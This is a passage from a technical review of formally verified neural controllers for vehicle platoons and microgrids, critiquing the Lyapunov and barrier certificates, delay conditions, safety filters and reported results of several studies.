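A different condition, applied at every step, closes the gap by replacing each $V_j(x_{j,k})$ in the 2025 condition with the highest value of $V_j$ over the current step and the previous $\tau$ steps. With gains of 0.6 and 0.3, delays of up to five steps and no disturbance, the highest recent value in the platoon then falls by at least 10% every six steps instead of every step. With a disturbance, the bound still settles at ten times the disturbance's size. The new condition is stricter, so fewer controllers would pass, and it shares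 the 2025 condition's problem with lasting changes of speed.

The check in the follow-up has two stages. Where some agent's $V$ is above 0.15, the researchers test the Razumikhin condition on states the system can reach within 50 steps. Where every agent's $V$ is below 0.15, they require the 2025 condition to hold everywhere. In both stages, they test a grid of points with a margin.

The result has other weaknesses besides the gap in the theorem. The researchers set the disturbance to zero and found the reachable states by simulation, which can miss some of them. The 50-step horizon is based on the assumption that values shrink by 5% per step, but the paper's formula with $p=1.01$ gives about 0.5% for a delay of one step and less for longer delays. The horizon would have to be about 500 steps for a one-step delay and about 1,500 for delays of up to five steps. The second stage also tests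 only present states, although the next state depends on old messages.

With delays of up to five steps, the recent history of a vehicle and the one ahead consists of 24 numbers. A grid of sample points at the stated spacing of 0.05 would need about $10^{31}$ points to cover a region one unit wide in each dimension. The check of a 50-vehicle platoon took only 380 seconds with these delays, compared with 377 for a delay of one step, so it must have covered either a very narrow region or far fewer points than the theorem requires. The check of 50 inverters took about 2,000 seconds. Neither check finished within five hours when certificates were not copied between similar agents.

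The simulations with delayed messages measure the root-mean-square error over all agents and times. The predictor in the table uses a model to estimate current values from old data.

| Controller | Platoon, wave of 4 m/s | Platoon, wave of 7 m/s | Microgrid, start at 0.5 rad/s | Microgrid, start at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 | 2.23 | 0.082 | 0.137 |
| Original with predictor | 1.04 | 2.12 | 0.082 | 0.138 |
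| NeurISS | 0.86 | 1.81 | 0.079 | 0.142 |
| 2025 method | 0.95 | 1.97 | 0.119 | 0.171 |
| Delay-aware method | 0.81 | 1.78 | 0.072 | 0.133 |

The delay-aware controllers have the lowest error in every column, though their lead over NeurISS is only 2% for the larger speed wave. The 2025 method does worse than the uncertified original on the microgrid, by 45% for the smaller disturbance. Certifying a controller without accounting for delay can therefore make it perform worse when messages arrive late.

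A low average error is also weak evidence that a system meets the requirements in the earlier sections, because the average can fall while the gain between two particular vehicles stays above 1 or while the frequency briefly passes a limit. The microgrid disturbances are also small. A deviation of 1 rad/s is 0.16 Hz, which is within Britain's standard range. The researchers leave safety certificates for systems with delays to future work.

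## Verified collision avoidance for whole platoons

None of the platoon certificates in the last two sections rules out a collision. The proofs for two cars do, but they don't show that a long line of cars settles down after a disturbance. A few studies have tried to prove both collision avoidance and settling for many vehicles, using either one function for the whole platoon or a small function for each vehicle.

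### One function for a platoon of unlike vehicles

Shaham and Padır (2024), in *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon*, trained one controller for vehicles that respond at different rates. In their model each vehicle receives a target speed and approaches it with its own time constant $\tau_i$:

$$\dot v_i = \frac{v_i^{\text{target}} - v_i}{\tau_i}.$$

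The network computes an acceleration $u_i$ from the gap error and the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. Software in the vehicle converts $u_i$ to the target speed $v_i + \tau_i u_i$. The time constant $\tau_i$ then cancels, leaving $\dot v_i = u_i$ for every vehicle, so one network can control them all.

The conversion works only if the software uses the correct $\tau_i$. If it assumes 0.3 seconds and the true value is 0.4, a request to brake at 3 m/s² produces only 2.25 m/s². The vehicles in the model also differ only in $\tau_i$, so they can all brake equally hard. This leaves out differences in maximum braking, which matter most for the safe gap in an emergency stop.

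The stability proof uses a single Lyapunov function $V$ of every gap error and speed difference in the platoon. $V$ must be positive away from the target state and shrink by a fixed fraction at each step. For each condition, a solver searches for the state with the worst violation. The networks use leaky ReLU neurons, which have a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones, so the search can be written as a mixed-integer linear program with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. The solver finds the true maximum violation, and the condition holds if it is zero.

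Shaham and Padır address safety only through a training penalty on short gaps. A verified $V$ could still rule out collisions while the leader holds its speed, if the vehicles start with $V$ below a level that guarantees every gap is positive. They report neither such a level nor the size of the region they verified.

### Why the proof stopped at three vehicles

The method produced verified controllers for one, two and three vehicles. It failed for more than three vehicles even when every error lay within ±0.1, and Shaham and Padır stopped after 1,000 training rounds, or about 18 hours.

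One cause is the size of the search. $V$ has 16 neurons, and the solver has to evaluate it both before and after the step. Each vehicle's controller has another 16. Three vehicles therefore need about 80 yes-or-no variables, and each further vehicle adds at least 16. Each variable can double the number of combinations. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also identifies network size and the number of state variables as bottlenecks for barrier functions.

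The network for $V$ also has to widen as the platoon grows. Five vehicles have ten state variables, but the first layer of $V$ has only eight neurons, each receiving one weighted sum of them. Some non-zero state makes all eight sums zero. The network's output for that state is the same as for the target, so $V$ is zero there and the first condition fails, whatever weights training produces.

Shaham and Padır used the number five to train the controller for their hardware test, without verifying it. They ran four small F1Tenth cars around an oval track of about 4 by 8 metres with a desired gap of 0.75 metres. The lead car sped up to almost 4 m/s on the straights and slowed to about 1.5 m/s in the curves, then stopped suddenly after 30 seconds. The learned controller caused no collisions in ten trials, whereas under a linear controller cars sometimes hit each other during the final stop.

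They also simulated 100 vehicles, again with an unverified controller, at 20 to 25 m/s and a desired gap of 5 metres. The learned controller had no collisions in ten runs, while the linear one had many towards the back of the platoon. Ten runs without a collision show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. The simulations did not include an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, a braking delay of a quarter of a second is enough to close a 5-metre gap, even if both vehicles have the same brakes.

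### Two small functions for each vehicle

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle its own Lyapunov function $V_i$ and barrier function $h_i$. "Reach while avoid" means that every agent reaches its goal region and stays there without ever entering an unsafe set. (An earlier method, *Formal Estimation of Collision Risks for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), also used a barrier-type function per vehicle, for a leader and 99 followers, but it estimates the risk of a collision over a limited time.)

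The conditions involve only the vehicle itself and its current neighbours:

$$\dot V_i \le \sum_j \lambda_{ij}V_j, \qquad \dot h_i \ge \sum_j \mu_{ij}h_j.$$

In both, the weight on a neighbour must be zero or positive, which makes the table of weights a Metzler matrix. The $\lambda$ weights must also form a Hurwitz matrix, which means that all the values would decay exponentially to zero if every inequality were an equality.

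Suppose two followers satisfy $\dot V_1 \le -V_1$ and $\dot V_2 \le -V_2 + 2V_1$. $V_2$ may rise while the first follower is far from its goal, but the weighted sum $3V_1+V_2$ changes at a rate of at most $-V_1-V_2$. The sum therefore shrinks at a rate of at least a third of its value per second, and both vehicles reach their goals. The proof for any number of vehicles uses such a weighted sum.

This does not establish string stability. If every vehicle has the same weights, −1 for itself and 2 for the vehicle ahead, the matrix is Hurwitz for a platoon of any length. But the bound for the tenth vehicle behind the first rises to 128 times the first vehicle's starting value before it falls. The 2025 string-stability method from the same group prevents this growth by limiting the sum of each vehicle's gains.

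For one vehicle, the barrier condition is the continuous-time form of the one in the opening section. Let $h$ be the spare gap, meaning the distance beyond what the vehicle needs, and suppose $h$ starts at 10 metres with $\dot h \ge -0.5h$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(h\,e^{0.5t}\big) = (\dot h + 0.5h)\,e^{0.5t} \ge 0,$$

so $h\,e^{0.5t}$ never falls below 10, and $h \ge 10e^{-0.5t}$. The spare gap is at least 3.7 metres after two seconds and 7 centimetres after ten, but it never reaches zero.

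When the condition includes neighbours' terms, a vehicle's spare gap still can't fall below zero, because at zero its own term vanishes and the neighbours' terms are not negative. Among safe vehicles, the neighbours' terms make the condition stricter, although Zhou and colleagues present them as a form of cooperation. If a vehicle has 1 metre to spare, its neighbour has 10 and the neighbour's weight is 0.2, the vehicle's spare gap must grow at 1.5 m/s or more. Without the neighbour's term, it could shrink at up to 0.5 m/s. Any set of barriers that satisfies the joint condition therefore also satisfies the separate one. The useful cooperation comes from letting $h_i$ and the controller depend on the neighbours' positions and speeds.

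### From three followers to three hundred

The platoon test has a leader and three followers, which start from a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers used the counterexample loop from the previous section, with Marabou as the verifier. Zhou and colleagues compared repeating all of this for each platoon size with reusing the three-follower result:

| Followers | Full retraining and verification | Reuse of the three-follower result |
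|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
| 6 | 7,207 s | not reported |
| 30 | timed out | 2,223 s |
| 300 | timed out | 2,223 s |

The times in the last column are identical because reuse needs no new computation. The paper includes no driving results for 30 or 300 vehicles, so the table shows only how much computation the method saves.

The theorem behind the reuse has the same one-to-one matching error as the 2025 version, so it doesn't cover larger platoons. Matching each vehicle's surroundings separately, as in the five-truck example, can repair this for the barrier functions. That isn't enough for the Lyapunov functions, because the matrix for a larger platoon may not be Hurwitz. For example, if each vehicle has a weight of −1 for itself and 0.6 for each adjacent vehicle, the matrix is Hurwitz for three or four vehicles but not for five. This problem does not arise if each vehicle depends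 only on those ahead.

Zhou and colleagues measured the average time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and the error in following the desired speed. They give no collision rates for any platoon size.

| Controller | Speed error | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.384 | 27.4 |
| Separate certificate for each vehicle | 0.435 | 24.0 |
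| Cooperative certificates | 0.429 | 27.9 |

The certified controller's average time to collision is 2% higher than the original's, and its speed error is 12% higher. Average time to collision is a poor measure of safety because it can be high despite a near-crash. For example, nine readings of 31 seconds and one of half a second average about 28 seconds.

### Conditions that no network can meet

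The verifier also has to check the sign of $h_i$. The published conditions require $h_i$ to be negative at every unsafe state and at least $\epsilon_0$, a positive constant, at every other state. No continuous function can meet both conditions, because it would have to take values between 0 and $\epsilon_0$ along any path from a safe state to an unsafe one. A neural network is continuous, so a complete check should always fail. The software may have left a band of unchecked states between the two sets or allowed a tolerance, but the paper mentions neither.

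Braking limits cause a related problem. The followers can brake at 5 m/s², so one closing on a slower vehicle at a steady 15 m/s needs 22.5 metres to avoid hitting it. At 20 metres it hasn't crashed yet, but no command can prevent a crash. If the unsafe set contains only gaps that are too short, the published conditions require $h_i$ to be positive in this state too, and the barrier condition must then fail somewhere before the crash.

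Both problems disappear if $h_i$ needs to be positive only at the intended starting states. The verifier checks the network's actual, limited commands, so a function that passed would exclude every state from which the controller can't avoid a collision. The proof would cover every starting state where all the $h_i$ are non-negative. Zhou and colleagues plot this region for one vehicle but don't give its limits in metres and metres per second, so readers can't tell whether it covers a hard-braking leader or a close cut-in.

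The allowance for model error is incomplete. Unlike in 2025, the researchers add nothing for the space between the grid points where they measure the learned model's error, so the proof holds only if the error is no larger between those points. They do add an allowance for the time step, and it can be large. Suppose $h_i$ is the gap minus a fixed minimum, closing speeds reach 10 m/s and accelerations reach 5 m/s². With steps of 0.1 seconds, the allowance is at least 1.6 m/s. At the rate of −0.5 from the example, a vehicle that holds a steady gap must then stay at least 3.2 metres above the minimum. For the Lyapunov functions, the allowance makes the condition impossible to satisfy at rest, which was also a flaw of the 2025 method.

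The model leaves out engine lag, message delays and outside disturbances. In the tests, the leader changed speed randomly or followed recorded drives from the self-driving company Waymo, and the theorems don't cover such speed changes. Zhou and colleagues leave delays and disturbances to future work.

The stability proof allows neighbourhoods to change as vehicles move. Each $V_i$ depends only on its own vehicle, so it doesn't jump when a neighbour appears, and losing a neighbour only removes a positive term from the limit. The barrier $h_i$, however, also depends on the neighbours' states. When a car cuts in, those inputs change instantly, and $h_i$ could drop from 8 to −2 without passing through zero. The safety proof assumes that $h_i$ changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover the cut-in.

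### Filters that keep a full stop available

A barrier function can also run while the vehicle drives. Like the monitor for the two-car highway proof, it then acts as a filter, changing the learned controller's command as little as possible. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show why many such filters fail when braking is limited. Like the gap-only barrier in the opening section, these filters check only one step ahead, so they may not trigger braking until it is too late to stop.

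The new filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked fully to a standstill along its route, and applies the condition to the smallest margin in that prediction. If a car needs 16 metres to stop and is 20 metres from a stopped vehicle, the margin is about 4 metres, not 20. Full braking by all vehicles always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. Each vehicle computes its own command from one broadcast of positions, speeds and routes. In car-following, the rear vehicle gets the larger share of the permitted change.

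Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation at a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, using deliberately unsafe controllers. Each row of the table covers 60 one-minute runs, except the second, which combines five filters. Collisions include contact with the edge of the lane.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
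|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – |
| Full braking whenever the learned command fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

One of the five measured distances exactly as the new filter does and still had 0.61 collisions per km, so the short look-ahead caused the collisions. Because the simulator used the same equations as the filter, the zero-collision result tests the theorem and the code but not the vehicle model.

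The theorem should carry over to a platoon, since a single lane is a simple route, but its assumption of instant, reliable messages matters more there. The filter allows two identical cars to drive 10 centimetres apart at 50 km/h, because its prediction has both brake at the same moment. If the rear car starts to brake 0.1 seconds late, it needs a gap of 1.4 metres.

### Vehicles that join too fast

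All these proofs assume the platoon starts in a safe state, which may not be true when a vehicle joins. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, guarantee recovery from an unsafe state. Each car has a function that measures how far the car is from its safe set, and only the total over the platoon has to fall. If one car's violation drops from 3 to 1 while a neighbour's rises from 0 to 1, the total falls from 3 to 2. A safe car may therefore give up some of its gap to help an unsafe one, a case the barrier theorem of Zhou, Wu and Yang doesn't cover.

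At each step, an optimiser plans ahead for the whole platoon and finds the smallest unavoidable violations of the safety constraints. A filter then keeps the learned commands from causing larger ones. In simulations, platoons of 5 and 40 cars returned to safe spacing even though two followers began in contact with the cars ahead and every controller commanded an acceleration of 10 m/s².

Ohnemus and colleagues ran a hardware test with four miniature cars in which a car twice approached the back of the platoon too fast. The gaps temporarily fell below the permitted minimum of 0.8 metres, but the cars recovered without a collision. The researchers had switched off the check that would normally accept or reject a joining car, and one central computer solved the optimisation for all the cars. The theory assumes a perfect model and guarantees that the platoon eventually returns to the safe set.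 It rules out a collision before then only if the permitted temporary violations are smaller than the gap.

### Human drivers in the line

Xu and colleagues also compared their controllers with 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the same roundabout. The median trip was 14% shorter with the controllers, and there were no collisions. However, the simulation replaced every human driver with an automated vehicle, so it did not test the filter with drivers who ignore the plan.

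*Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) includes human drivers. Its barrier for vehicle $i$ is the spare gap $h_i = s_i - T v_i$, where $s_i$ is the gap, $v_i$ the speed and $T$ the desired headway. An automated car can't control the driver behind it, but it can speed up to make room. The method therefore requires the human's spare gap to be at least a fraction $k$ of the automated car's. If $k$ is 0.5 and the automated car has 4 metres to spare, the human must have at least 2, and the automated car can help by giving up some of its own spare gap. The published derivation has a sign error here that, taken literally, would make the automated car brake when the human is too close.

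A network predicts the human driver's acceleration, and its recorded errors are used to set a margin that should cover the true value with a chosen probability at each step. At 99% and ten steps per second, the margin would still miss the true value about six times a minute. The filter can also relax the human-driven car's safety constraint when it conflicts with the automated car's own safety. That is the right priority, but it leaves the human-driven car without a guarantee, and no automated car can prevent the driver behind from accelerating into it.
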